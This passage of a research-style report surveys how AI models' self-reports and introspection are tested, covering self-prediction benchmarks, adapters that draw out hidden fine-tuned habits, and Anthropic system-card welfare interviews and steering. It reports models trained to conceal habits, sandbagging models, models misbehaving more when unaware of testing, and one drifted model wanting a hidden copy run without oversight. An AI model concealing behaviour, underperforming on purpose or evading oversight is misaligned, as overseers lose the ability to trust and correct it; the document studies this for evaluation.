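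A more demanding check is to change the question as well. In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) trained Llama models to say which of ten sentences contained an injection, then asked them which of two injections was stronger. The smallest model, with about a billion parameters, improved from 9.6 to 60.6 percent on the trained task, where guessing gives 10 percent. On the untrained task its average rose from 30.2 percent to at most 52.2 percent. Guessing gives 50 percent there, so on average the model only rose from below chance to about chance, though the paper presents this as generalisation. Something did transfer, because at the best combinations of layer and strength the model was always right, compared with 49.9 percent at best before training. Under the most favourable training set-up for each, the 3-billion-parameter model gained 2.8 points on average and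 the 8-billion-parameter model gained 8.5, reaching 52.6 percent. Whether any of this carries over to natural settings, such as noticing anomalous reasoning, remains open.

Anthropic describes a similar limit in research on training models to report their own learned behaviours. An earlier method worked for narrow behaviours from one type of fine-tuning but did not generalise well to behaviours from other types.

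Training a model on one family of interventions and testing it on quite different ones would provide better evidence. For example, a model trained only on added concept vectors could be tested on deleted attention heads, activations swapped in from another text, or altered weights, mixed with strange prompts that it should not report as interventions. If it detected the new interventions without false alarms on the prompts, it would have learned more than how to recognize particular vectors. That still wouldn't prove that the ability existed before training, though an overseer who only wants to detect interventions may not care where it came from. The origin does matter when a developer tests a specially trained copy but releases the ordinary model. Ferrara's small Qwen model made no errors after training for the test, while the ordinary version performed at chance.

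### What an evaluator should report

An evaluator should report a default score for the model that the developer will release, using a plain prompt chosen in advance, to measure how often the model would report steering without help. A second score, measured with elicitation, shows how much the model may detect without reporting it. This matters for any safety test that relies on the model not noticing that it is being steered. Each score needs its own false-positive rate, measured under the same prompt, because a helpful-looking document can badly distort that rate, as it did with Llama-3.3-70B. If the gap between the two scores is large, the default score may not last, because a different prompt or further post-training could close the gap.

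The best of 24 prompts will look good partly by luck, so the evaluator should choose the prompt on one set of concepts, report its score on another, and publish the results for every prompt tried. At least one prompt should describe the intervention falsely. If the model agrees with the false description as readily as with the true one, its "yes" does not confirm that a description is true.

Developers need to disclose any training on similar questions, including training for a different purpose that used the same kind of vector. Mere exposure to descriptions of the test might also improve a model's score. A single document containing Lindsey's abstract greatly changed Qwen's answers, and models trained since 2025 may well have been trained on that paper and its replications. A newer model's higher score could partly reflect this, and outside evaluators can't tell from the score alone. They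 can reduce the problem by keeping some types of intervention unpublished and using them only for the final test.

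## Testing whether a model describes its own behaviour correctly

Tests of how a model describes its own behaviour rarely require white-box access, so outside evaluators can run them on commercial models too. It is harder to determine what a correct description is based on. If a model correctly reports that it avoids financial risk, the report may draw on information inside the model, or it may repeat what people generally write about AI assistants.

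### Predicting its own answers

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) designed a test to separate these possibilities. They reasoned that a model with privileged access to its own tendencies should predict its own behaviour better than another model can, even if the other model was trained on examples of the first model's behaviour.

In one test, researchers ask a model for the next country after "Laos, Peru, Fiji", and it answers "Togo". In a separate conversation, they ask the model to suppose it had received that prompt and to name the second character of its response. The right answer is "o". They ask about a property of the response because a model asked for the response itself could ignore the word "suppose" and answer the prompt. They also ask, in other questions, whether the model would give an even number or whether it would choose the more wealth-seeking of two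 options. The model must answer without writing out any reasoning.

The researchers trained each model on 30,000 questions of this kind about its own behaviour. For each model, they then trained a second model on the same number of questions about the first model's behaviour, and tested both on sets of prompts that neither had seen.

After training to predict behaviour, Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5 percent of the time, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama's correctly only 31.8 percent of the time. GPT-4o scored 49.4 percent on itself, and Llama scored 36.6 percent on GPT-4o. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so greater general ability can't explain the advantage. A lack of data doesn't explain it either, because GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35 percent after 10,000 examples. Without the training, however,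 the models predicted themselves only about as well as they would have by always guessing the most common answer.

In a second experiment, the researchers changed the behaviour of the trained GPT-4o by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This training included no questions about hypothetical behaviour. On prompts where GPT-4o's behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4 percent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 percent of the time. The predictions partly followed the change in behaviour, which is evidence of grounding.

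The method failed on longer outputs. Models could not predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of a story's main character, or the length of their own response. Binder and colleagues suspect that the model works out its answer internally and then identifies the property it was asked about, which it can do for one word but not for a whole story.

The advantage also disappeared when the models predicted whether Llama would abandon its answer if a user asked "Are you sure?", a question that matters for safety. Llama was right 74.5 percent of the time and GPT-4o 76.5 percent, where guessing gives 50 percent. The researchers also concede that their tasks have no practical use, because anyone who wants to know how a model would answer a prompt can give it the prompt.

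### What the advantage means

Researchers disagree about whether better self-prediction amounts to introspection. Lindsey discusses an argument that models are better at predicting models that resemble them, so each predicts itself best simply because nothing resembles it more. Lindsey attributes the advantage to a model's privileged access to the abstractions it has learned, but does not think this shows that the model is aware of its own processing. Singh and colleagues point out that the task requires nothing second-order, because the network can answer "o" by computing "Togo" and taking its second letter, without representing the fact that the answer is its own.

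The advantage does not appear reliably on useful questions, so a safety evaluator cannot set this dispute aside. Song and colleagues asked models to judge the temperature at which they had produced a text, and the models did no better than chance or than other models making the same judgement. By contrast, *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned to explain parts of their own processing, such as the effect of removing part of the input, explained themselves better than other models explained them, even when the other models were more capable. However, explanations also improved when the explaining model was more similar to its target, as expected under the resemblance argument. A review of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that privileged access is possible on certain tasks under favourable conditions,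 but is neither universal nor reliable.

### Introspect-Bench

Binder and colleagues saw an advantage only after training their models. *Me, Myself, and π*, a paper from a group at Carnegie Mellon University, presents Introspect-Bench, which tests models without such training. The π stands for a model's policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability that its next word after the text $s$ is $a$. The paper defines policy introspection as working out some fact about this policy without first generating the text. It uses "mechanistic introspection" for working out facts about weights and activations, which the benchmark doesn't test.

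Policy introspection has three forms in this taxonomy. A model may foresee its next few words (short-term), foresee where a long output will end up (long-term), or work backwards from an output to the prompt that produced it (inverse). Four tasks, with 796 items in all, cover these forms:

| Task | What the model has to do | Scores of the ten named models |
|---|---|---|
| K-th word | Say which word will appear at a given position in its answer | 38.2–60.4% |
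| Ethical dilemma | Predict how it will choose after reasoning at length | 54.1–70.3% |
| Prompt reconstruction | Say which of several paraphrased prompts led to a given answer | 36.3–60.7% |
| Heads-Up | Write clues from which a fresh copy of itself can guess a secret word | 91.0–99.2% |

Grok 4.1 Fast had the highest average, at 66.9 percent, just ahead of Llama 3.3 70B at 66.7 percent. No model led on every task, and Grok ranked first mostly because of its prompt reconstruction score. The Heads-Up task hardly distinguishes the models. Low prompt reconstruction scores are hard to interpret because the paper describes five candidate prompts but its sample question lists three, so guessing could give either 20 or 33 percent.

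The ethical dilemmas provide the most interesting result. The researchers generated 750 dilemmas and kept 196 on which three judge models disagreed strongly. They let the tested model reason at length and recorded its probabilities of choosing each option, $p$. Next they asked it, without reasoning, to predict those probabilities, $p'$, and separately asked for its immediate choice, $p^*$. They measured the distance between two sets of probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when they are identical:

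$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x)\,\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

Suppose a model chooses option A 80 percent of the time after reasoning, predicts that it will do so 70 percent of the time, and has an immediate preference for A of 40 percent (invented figures). The prediction diverges from the considered choice by about 0.03, and the immediate preference diverges from it by about 0.33. GPT-5.2 showed this pattern, as its predictions were much closer to its considered choices than its immediate preferences were. The paper concludes that models have access to their long-term behaviour before they act it out.

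A simpler explanation is that asking for the outcome of careful reasoning makes the model consider the dilemma more carefully. The paper's analysis of Qwen3-32B's internals is consistent with this. Under the prediction prompt, a late layer spread its attention over more of the text, and the researchers conjecture that this produces a broader analysis of the dilemma. That would bring the prediction closer to the choice the model makes after reasoning, without any self-knowledge.

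The paper reports, as evidence of privileged access, that models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). Unlike in Binder's experiment, the other models were not trained on the target's behaviour. A model that answers every such question by working out its own reply will match itself best, so this result doesn't distinguish privileged access from resemblance between predictor and target. The advantage may also be small. In the paper's score table, a row for self-introspection averages 64.2 percent, compared with a mean of 63.4 percent for the ten named models, and is below their mean on two of the four tasks.

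### Stated intentions and actions

An evaluator can learn little about a general tendency, such as flattery or recklessness, from a model's prediction of a single word. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) tested whether questionnaires could reveal such tendencies. The study appeared at NeurIPS and covered 11 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick. All 11 are older than the current leading models.

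The researchers compared two kinds of questionnaire. One was the Big Five, a standard personality inventory that measures broad traits such as cautiousness. The other was based on the Theory of Planned Behavior, which is used to predict a specific action from a person's intention, attitude, perceived social pressure and sense of control. In the second questionnaire, the researchers asked whether the model intended to turn over cards carefully in this particular card game, rather than whether it was cautious in general.

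Each model then did four tasks. The researchers measured risk-taking by how many cards the model turned over in the card game. To measure sycophancy, they had it answer a moral dilemma, showed it a conflicting opinion and checked whether it changed its answer. For honesty, they compared its confidence in factual answers with whether those answers were right. They tested for implicit bias with a text version of the Implicit Association Test, which measures stereotyped associations between words.

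The researchers repeated this under 54 conditions per model, varying the temperature, random seed, background instructions and questionnaire version. They calculated the correlation between self-report and behaviour within each model. A correlation of 1 means the two rise and fall together, 0 means they have no linear relationship, and a negative value means one rises as the other falls.

| Behaviour | Self-report and task in one conversation | Self-report and task in separate conversations | Consistency of the behaviour itself between the two set-ups |
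|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

Within one conversation, the specific questionnaire did about as well as similar ones do with people, with an average correlation of 0.40 excluding the implicit bias task. The Big Five predicted almost nothing, and its best correlations on the other three tasks were between 0.06 and 0.07.

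Models' self-reports about sycophancy no longer matched their behaviour when the researchers put the questionnaire and the behaviour test in separate conversations. The questionnaire seems to have acted as a mild instruction while it was still in the conversation. One version asked about relying on independent judgement and another about deferring when uncertain, and models tended to adopt whichever policy they had just evaluated. Removing the questionnaire left the self-reports fairly stable (a correlation of 0.59 between the two set-ups) but changed the behaviour. In Qwen3-235B, the behaviour almost reversed, with a correlation of −0.96.

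Implicit bias hardly depended on the conversation, so the correlation between models' self-reports and their behaviour remained, but it was negative. Models gave more stereotyped answers in conditions where they stated a stronger intention to avoid bias. An interviewer who believed those statements would have ranked the conditions by bias in the wrong order.

Across all the tasks, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive link between self-reports and behaviour when the two were measured in separate conversations. For Qwen3-235B, the link fell from 0.72 to −0.14. Giving the models one of 30 detailed personas made their self-reports steadier but did not restore the link in any of the other nine models.

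These correlations measure whether self-reports and behaviour vary together, not whether the self-reports are true. A model that always described itself as honest and always was honest would show no correlation, because nothing would vary. Changing the random seed also doesn't give a model a new disposition, so there may have been little to predict. The collapse in correlation on sycophancy therefore doesn't prove that the models described themselves falsely, but it does show that agreement within one conversation is poor evidence that their self-descriptions are accurate.

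Users of a released model will not usually have asked it about its intentions first. Evaluators who interview a model before release, as some developers report doing in their system cards, should therefore hold the interview in one conversation and test the behaviour in others, with no trace of the interview in the prompt. The questions should also name the behaviour of interest, since answers to "Are you cautious?" predicted so little. Kocielnik and colleagues warn that an audit confined to single conversations could underestimate sycophancy and lead to "misleading safety certifications".

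### Training models to confess

Interviewing a model is even less useful when it has learned to hide the behaviour being tested. In *Introspection Adapters* (2026), Shenoy, Yang and colleagues addressed this by training an add-on that makes a model describe habits it acquired in fine-tuning. Most of the team belonged to Anthropic or its fellowship programme.

Researchers fine-tuned hundreds of copies of one model, usually Llama 3.3 70B, to give each copy a known habit. One copy plays down car safety problems, another mentions tidal pools whatever the subject, and a third introduces errors when a user asks it to fix spelling.

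Next they trained a single adapter, a small set of extra weights that they can attach to any of the copies. Write $M$ for the original model, $\Delta_i$ for the changes that give copy $i$ its habit, $b_i$ for a description of that habit, and $A$ for the adapter. Training adjusts only $A$, to minimise

$$-\log p_{M \oplus \Delta_i \oplus A}(b_i \mid x)$$

averaged over the copies and over general questions $x$, such as whether the model has any unusual characteristics. The symbol $\oplus$ means attaching a set of changes. In other words, the adapter learns to make the correct description more likely in every copy, and since it is the same for all of them, it can't just memorise one habit. A second round of training rewards accurate descriptions over invented ones.

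The main test was AuditBench, a collection of 56 models with hidden habits such as opposing AI regulation or serving a country's interests. Their creators had also trained them not to confess. With the adapter attached, 50 of the 56 models (89 percent) described their habit correctly in at least one response to a fixed set of questions, which is a low standard.

A more realistic test is to give the adapter to an AI investigator, which questions the model and submits ten guesses about its habit. With the adapter, at least one guess was right in 59 percent of investigations on average, compared with 53 percent for the next-best tool and 44 percent for the best white-box tool.

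The adapter also gave some useful results on models quite unlike its training examples. One model had 52 related habits, all serving a hidden goal of scoring well with the system that graded it. With the adapter, the model reported 16 of these habits, compared with two without it, but it never mentioned the goal, which would have mattered most to a safety evaluator.

### False confessions

Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge that the adapter has a high false-positive rate. When they attach it to a model without any of the trained habits, the model tends to claim habits from the adapter's training set. Their usual measure, the proportion of correct descriptions, doesn't count these false claims.

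One experiment tested the adapter on two models that the UK AI Security Institute had built to sandbag, meaning to deliberately underperform. Ten earlier detection methods had failed to identify these models reliably. With the adapter, they claimed some form of sandbagging in 33 percent of responses, compared with a false-positive rate of 15.8 percent among AuditBench models that don't sandbag. If one model in a hundred sandbags, a single confession raises the probability that a model is sandbagging from 1 percent to about 2 percent. Collecting many responses from each model would help if the false-positive rate were stable, but the researchers caution that they measured it on a limited set of models and had no harmless models on which to check it.

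The models' descriptions of sandbagging were mostly wrong in their details. They typically said they would answer some type of question badly unless the user gave a password, which was the form of sandbagging in the adapter's training data.

In another experiment, nine models had learned to comply with harmful requests written in code. A summary program condensed each model's confessions into five ranked guesses, and the right answer was among them 57.8 percent of the time. In the example the paper prints in full, the correct guess, uncritical compliance, ranks second, behind a common false confession about playing down medical emergencies.

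Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, independently tested the method on eight fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B. They asked each version 100 questions, five times each, and counted a question as a hit if any of the five responses described the target behaviour. The hit rate was 100 percent for a model that inserts French phrases into English replies, and zero for one that switches to French entirely. Changing only the settings used to implant the French-phrase behaviour reduced its hit rate from nearly 100 percent to nearly zero.

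Across all eight models, 59 percent of the adapter's responses described a distinctive behaviour that the model did not have. For two models where the method failed, the figure was at least 99 percent. One of the eight was a control with no planted habit, and most of the wrong responses about it also described distinctive behaviours it did not have.

Kutsyk and Zieliński were promoting a rival method, which had a false-confession rate of 29 percent. Six independent raters estimated a 1.3- to 1.7-fold improvement, so "roughly half" somewhat overstates it. Their method also requires a new adapter for each model and access to the data that produced the behaviour, which outside evaluators seldom have.

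### The model's introspection or an outside tool

Shenoy and colleagues favour the view that the adapter brings out a model's latent ability to report what it already knows about itself, though it might instead be a separate tool that reads the model's internal state and describes it. In Qwen3-14B, a much smaller adapter attached to a single layer did 68.9 percent as well as the full one, and even adding one fixed vector more than doubled the rate of correct reports. They also looked closely at one habit, writing safety warnings into every sentence. Without the adapter, words related to this habit appeared in the model's middle layers but faded before the output.

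A network can contain information without using it to describe itself. The adapter's training also influences what the models report. Adding harmless personas to that training reduced correct reports of harmful behaviour on AuditBench from 40.5 to 25.6 percent on average, as one would expect if the adapter had learned what hidden habits tend to look like. The published paper doesn't claim that its models introspect in Binder's sense of knowing something that their training data couldn't reveal, although an abstract of the work in the ICML conference listings uses the phrase "faithful introspection".

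For a release decision, the adapter is best treated as an auditing tool. A good score with the adapter is weak evidence about the ordinary model, as with any specially trained copy. Without the adapter, Qwen models of every size tested reported their habits less than 10 percent of the time.

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* suggests a way to check whether a model's self-report and its behaviour have a common source. The researchers fine-tuned models on decisions that implied certain preferences. They didn't train the models to describe those preferences, but some learned to do so accurately. The researchers then estimated how much each component of the network contributed to the decision and to the self-report. The two sets of contributions were more alike in models with accurate self-reports than in the others. If this holds outside a controlled setting, an evaluator could use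 it to judge a self-report without understanding its content, but would need white-box access.

### Natural behaviour

Evaluators who implant a habit in a model know what a correct self-description would be, but implanted habits may be unusually easy to detect. Fine-tuning a model on one narrow habit tends to leave traces in its activations even on unrelated prompts. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, argue that natural behaviour is different because it is usually caused by some feature of the prompt. Tools that translate activations into text had helped auditors find implanted habits, but they did not help predict natural behaviour.

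Shenoy's team found a related weakness when they tested two habits that were already in the model before they trained the adapter. The models reported these habits in only 8 and 10 percent of responses, compared with 22 and 26 percent when the team added the same habits after training the adapter. A developer looking for a flaw that arose during ordinary training would face the harder case, and even in that case the researchers tested only habits they had planted.

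Karvonen and colleagues established ground truth for unplanned behaviour by editing prompts. For example, Gemma-3-27B misread a short piece of code and gave the wrong range for a random number in 26 of 30 responses. When an AI investigator renamed the code's two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in one of 30, which showed that the original names had caused it. Evaluators can then ask the model whether renaming the parameters would change its answer, knowing that the correct response is yes. The researchers generated thousands of such investigations for one or two dollars each.

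They trained Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on these questions. Both improved substantially, including on types of prompt not in the training data, but did only about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which read the transcript and had no special training. The researchers then ran Binder's comparison on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, training each to predict both itself and the other. Neither model had any advantage in predicting itself. Larger models might have one, but for now an evaluator who wants to know why a model behaved oddly seems to lose nothing by asking a different model.

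Training models to give open-ended explanations worked less well. The explanations helped weak models predict what the target would do, but misled strong ones with confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

Each kind of ground truth leaves a different gap when the behaviour is natural:

| Ground truth | What it can establish | What it can't establish about natural behaviour |
|---|---|---|
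| The model's actual reply to a prompt | Whether it predicted that reply correctly | What it would do in situations the evaluator can't run |
| Its conduct in a separate behavioural test | Whether a stated tendency predicts conduct in that test | Whether it behaves the same way in real use |
| A habit implanted by fine-tuning | Whether a method can bring out a habit that the model conceals | Whether the method works on habits that nobody planted |
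| The effect of editing a prompt | Which feature of the prompt produced an unplanned behaviour | What happened inside the network, or why training produced the behaviour |

In all four cases the evaluator can find the answer without asking the model, so the self-report is useful mainly as practice for questions that can't be checked this way, such as whether an unspoken suspicion of being tested influenced a model's choice. Karvonen and colleagues defend using checkable questions as a proxy for these. If a model fails on the checkable questions, that is a bad sign for the harder ones. If it succeeds, that is a reason to trust its answers to the harder ones only to the extent that the two kinds of question are similar, and nobody has measured how similar they are.

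## Self-reports and steering in current pre-release assessments

Before releasing a model, Anthropic asks it for self-reports that nobody can check and publishes the results in a system card, the report that accompanies each new model. The cards also describe experiments in which Anthropic steers a model to make it less aware of being tested, then checks whether it behaves worse. Anthropic uses self-reports and steering separately in these assessments, whereas concept injection combines them.

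### Repeated interviews with Mythos Preview

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview includes automated interviews with the model about its own circumstances. The interviews are part of a welfare assessment, which looks for signs that a model might have experiences or interests that matter morally. Anthropic restricted the model to selected partners because of its hacking ability, not because of its interview answers.

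Claude Opus 4.6 interviewed Mythos Preview around 50 times on each of 17 topics, such as the model's lack of long-term memory and its potential to make harmful mistakes. The researchers told Opus 4.6 to vary its style, persona and follow-up questions. At the end of each interview, Mythos Preview gave its considered view, suggested a change that might improve its situation, and rated its feelings and its uncertainty on seven-point scales. It rated its feelings as mildly negative in 43.2 percent of answers, neutral in 20.9 percent and mildly positive in 33.8 percent.

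To measure consistency, another model compared the final summaries from interviews on the same topic. Mythos Preview averaged above 8, where 8 meant "highly consistent". To measure resistance to leading questions, the researchers told some interviewers to push for positive answers and others to push for negative ones, then compared the average ratings. Mythos Preview gave way somewhat but usually kept its core position, and it was harder to lead than the early Opus models.

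In 83 percent of interviews, the model warned that its self-reports might be unreliable because they came from its training. When interviewers asked why that was a concern, 96 percent of its explanations mentioned Anthropic's interest in shaping the answers. Only 57 percent mentioned that training might make the model give certain answers whatever its internal state, which is the most important problem for an introspection test.

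The warning is also a self-report, and the model may have learned it too. Anthropic used influence functions, which estimate how much individual training examples contributed to an output, to trace the model's expressions of uncertainty about its experiences. These often traced back to training material about Claude's character, specifically about whether models are conscious. The wording varied enough that Anthropic doubts the model was only reciting a script. Still, a model could repeat a true statement about the limits of its introspection without introspecting.

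### Comparing answers with emotion probes

Anthropic also compared Mythos Preview's answers with its activations, which is closer to an introspection test. The researchers had the model process stories whose characters felt a particular emotion and used the resulting activations to find a direction for that emotion concept. A linear probe then measured how strongly the model's activations aligned with that direction while it answered a question.

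Researchers asked the model 450 questions about its circumstances, such as how it felt about the conversation ending. A judge model rated the emotion expressed in each answer, and the researchers compared those ratings with the probe readings. The correlations ranged from 0.18 for calm to 0.46 for valence (how positive or negative an emotion is). Squaring these correlations shows that the two measures share only about 3 to 21 percent of their variation.

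These correlations compare the model's activations with another model's rating of how the answer sounds, not with the model's own ratings of its feelings. They can therefore show whether tone and activations agree, but not whether the answer is true.

Even a high correlation would be hard to interpret, because the probes respond to an emotion concept whether the emotion belongs to the model, a user or a fictional character. They also reflect what the model is about to write. A model about to write a contented sentence would probably activate its concept of contentment whether or not the sentence reflected any lasting state, so the comparison may partly measure the same thing twice. Anthropic acknowledges both properties of the probes and treats agreement between the different measures as modest evidence.

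Disagreements are also hard to interpret. In one answer, the model described "something that functions like resistance" but said it was not exactly distress. The judge gave this 1.2 out of 10 for expressed emotion, but the activation of depression concepts was two standard deviations above average. The model may have been understating a negative state, or the topic may have activated related concepts. Anthropic found that such mismatches were concentrated in answers that described an emotion without expressing it, which fits the second explanation at least as well.

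The card also cites a correlation between the model's task preferences and its representations of emotions "such as valence" as a reason for slightly more confidence in the self-reports. In the detailed results, however, the correlation between preference and valence ranged only from −0.14 to 0.22 across four Claude models. Arousal, or emotional intensity, correlated more strongly with preference, at 0.35 to 0.43. Preferred tasks seem to go with more intense emotion concepts, but not reliably with pleasant ones.

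### What Eleos AI found

Eleos AI, for which Shiller surveyed open models, also assessed Mythos Preview before its release. It conducted 259 interviews by hand and ran automated tests on two versions from partway through training. Its summary in Anthropic's card agrees with much of the company's assessment. The model was much less suggestible than Claude Opus 4 on these subjects, and when it reported introspecting, it reliably added that it couldn't verify the report.

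Eleos also compared Mythos Preview's stated preferences with its choices. The model was largely consistent about which tasks it said it preferred, but among harmless tasks, these statements only weakly predicted which ones it would choose. It tended to say that it preferred creative and complex tasks, yet it did not choose them over concrete and simple ones.

In Anthropic's own test, by contrast, the company offered the model pairs of tasks and told it to complete whichever it preferred, and the model favoured difficult tasks more strongly than the other models tested did. The two findings may not conflict, because Anthropic tested a different version of the model and included harmful tasks among the 3,600 it used. But the card's general statement that self-reports "tend to correlate well with behavior" is hard to reconcile with what Eleos found.

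Eleos confirmed one self-report by testing the model's behavior. A version of the model had told Eleos, without prompting, that it was reluctant to write upbeat corporate prose. Mythos Preview wrote such prose without protest when instructed to, but declined many of these tasks when told that the user didn't care whether they got done. It did not decline other mundane tasks in the same way. Testing the claim was far more informative than another interview in which the model repeated it.

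### The same method on later models

Anthropic has kept the interviews but changed some details. The figures in the table come from its cards for Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 (June 2026) and Mythos 5.1 (September). The Mythos 5.1 card also covers Fable 5.1, which has the same weights but stricter safeguards.

| | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics or opening questions | 17 | 41 | 41 |
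| Interviews on each | About 50 | About 40 | About 25 |
| Consistency score | Above 8 | 7.55 | 7.53 |
| Difference in rating between positive and negative leading interviewers | Shown only in a chart | 0.85 points | 0.69 points |
| How often the model warned that training may have shaped its answers | 83% of interviews | 82% of responses | 93.9% of responses |
| Strongest correlation with an emotion probe | 0.46, with a judge's rating | 0.40, with the model's own rating | No such comparison in the contents list |

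The lower consistency scores do not show that later models are less consistent, because the questions changed, a different Claude model conducted the interviews each time, and a score of 8 came to mean "essentially the same position". Anthropic describes the self-rated sentiment of Opus 5, released between the two later cards, as among the highest and most consistent it has measured. Opus 5 was also harder to lead, with a difference of 0.58 points.

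The Mythos 5 card improved the comparison with emotion probes by using the model's own rating of its feelings instead of a judge's impression. Researchers read 57 probes on the turn in which the model gave the rating, then correlated each reading with it. The strongest positive correlation was 0.40, for "refreshed", and the correlation for "exasperated" was −0.37. These are the strongest results from the 57 probes, so the typical probe correlated more weakly with the rating. The contents list of the Mythos 5.1 card has no corresponding entry.

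The Mythos 5 researchers also tested whether the model's views stayed the same after a long and difficult conversation. They added their questions to the end of transcripts in which it had drifted from its usual character, and its answers were sometimes substantively different. It asked Anthropic to thank it by name in one transcript, and in another it wanted a hidden copy of itself to run without the company's oversight. The researchers picked these transcripts as illustrations, and Mythos 5 drifted less than other recent models. Still, its consistency score describes the answers it gives in its usual character, and a safety evaluator would also want to know how it answers after drifting.

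Anthropic found that its newer models more often express concern that their self-reports are trained-in answers. This concern appeared in about 20 percent of summary opinions for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and about 80 percent for Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. The company does not think any change in training justifies the increase, and it does not attribute it to advanced self-awareness. It suggests that the concern may come from discussions of the problem in the models' training data.

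None of these three cards lists a concept-injection test, so the researchers never make a known change to the model's internal state and check whether its interview answers change accordingly.

### Why a consistent answer may be wrong

Consistency is worth measuring because a model that contradicts itself from one interview to the next can't be right every time. Perez and Long included it among their proposed checks for the same reason. But a high score can have two quite different causes, which the law of total variance separates. Write $r$ for the model's rating of its feelings and $s$ for the internal state that the rating is supposed to describe. Across many interviews,

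$$\mathrm{Var}(r) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(r \mid s)\big] + \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[r \mid s]\big)$$

The first term on the right measures how much the rating varies when the state stays the same, which is noise. The second measures how much the average rating changes with the state, as it should if the reports are accurate. A high consistency score means the total is small, so both terms must be small. The model may be accurately reporting a steady state, or its rating may have nothing to do with its state. For example, a model that is in a good state in half its interviews and a bad state in the other half, but always answers "mildly positive", is perfectly consistent and wrong half the time.

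The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, recalls concluding that something had gone wrong with both Claude Opus 4.7 and Anthropic's assessment of its welfare. The criticism was that Opus 4.7 seemed to have learned which answers its developer would approve of. A model could learn this without being trained on the welfare interviews, because a company that uses self-reports to judge whether training is going well will tend to keep whatever improves the reports, even if the underlying state stays the same.

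Several facts make this plausible. Self-rated sentiment jumped with Claude Opus 4.5, the first model for which Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of how the model should behave, was a large part of training. Anthropic had also made major improvements to its character training. It reports that these changes coincided with the jump but does not claim that they caused it. Eleos found that Mythos Preview's beliefs about itself closely matched the constitution's section on Claude's nature. Later models may also have been trained on descriptions of the test, since Mythos 5.1's training data runs to June 2026, two months after the Mythos Preview card described the interviews and how Anthropic scored them.

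However, Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, has said that the company knew of no training likely to damage the honesty of the self-reports. After talking to the company, thezvi is "far less worried" that it is making this mistake, though many disagreements remain. Training may also have changed both the state and the report, and interviews can't distinguish that from training that changed only the report.

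Resistance to leading questions is ambiguous in the same way. Rewording questions about Mythos Preview's circumstances positively hardly changed its emotion readings just before it answered. Average sadness fell from 0.014 to 0.007, compared with 0.043 when a user expressed distress. Anthropic treats this as resilience, but a model could also react identically to a curious question and a flattering one because it recognised both as part of an assessment. This was one of the objections to the similar result for Opus 4.7.

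A model's answers can still depend heavily on who is asking. Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 to choose between a change that would benefit the model and saving a user several hours of work. It chose its own benefit 47 percent of the time when the question was neutral and 80 percent when the question came from "the Anthropic model welfare team". Adding a note that training might lead models to undervalue their own welfare raised this to 90 percent. In Mythos 5, Anthropic found that introducing the question as a welfare interview also made the emotion readings more positive. Who is asking can therefore change a model's activations as well as its answers, so agreement between the two doesn't show that either would be the same in ordinary use.

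Anthropic could test its interviews more directly with tools it already has. Researchers could steer the model with the emotion vector for desperation, ask the usual questions and see whether the ratings fall. They would need a control, because the vector might push the model toward gloomy words without any introspection. They could, for example, ask it to rate a fictional character's feelings under the same steering. If both ratings fell equally, the change would be weak evidence of self-knowledge.

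### Suppressing awareness of being tested

A model may also answer questions about itself differently if it suspects a test. In one audit of Mythos Preview, a simulated user who claimed to be a long-time meditator asked the model about its consciousness and its access to its own states. The model took the questions at face value in its replies, but a tool that translates activations into text produced phrases about the exchange such as "sophisticated manipulation test".

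Across these audits, Anthropic found signs of evaluation awareness, mostly unspoken, in 7.6 percent of the model's turns and ambiguous signs in another 9.4 percent. In about 2,700 turns of real internal coding work, the rate was roughly 0.3 percent. The company uses steering to suppress this awareness and test whether it affects behaviour.

The card for Opus 4.6, from February 2026, explains the method. Anthropic's researchers wrote pairs of prompts that differed in whether they described a test. In one pair, the first prompt described an AI undergoing testing through a simulated conversation with a user, and the second described an AI having a conversation with a user. Subtracting the activations for the second prompt from those for the first gives a vector $v^{(\ell)}$ at each layer $\ell$. The researchers then subtracted a small amount of this vector from the residual stream $h^{(\ell)}$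 at every layer while the model took its safety tests:

$$h^{(\ell)} \leftarrow h^{(\ell)} - 0.1\,k\,v^{(\ell)}$$

The factor $k$ is the same for every layer and is set so that a strength of 1 corresponds to the average size of the activations in the middle layer. The researchers used a strength of 0.1 because stronger steering began to produce garbled or otherwise odd text.

They tried four such vectors, including one for fiction versus reality. As controls, they used vectors from pairs of sentences unrelated to safety, such as one about a train arriving at a station and one about a train leaving it. The cards call these random vectors, but they come from meaningful text, unlike the random directions in most concept-injection experiments.

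Only the vector contrasting testing with conversation had a clear effect. When steered with it, the model mentioned less often that it was being tested and misbehaved moderately more in the automated audits, mainly by cooperating with users who wanted to misuse it and with harmful background instructions. Its rate of misbehaviour rose above the unsteered rates of Claude Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 but stayed below that of Sonnet 4.5. The control vectors had much smaller effects.

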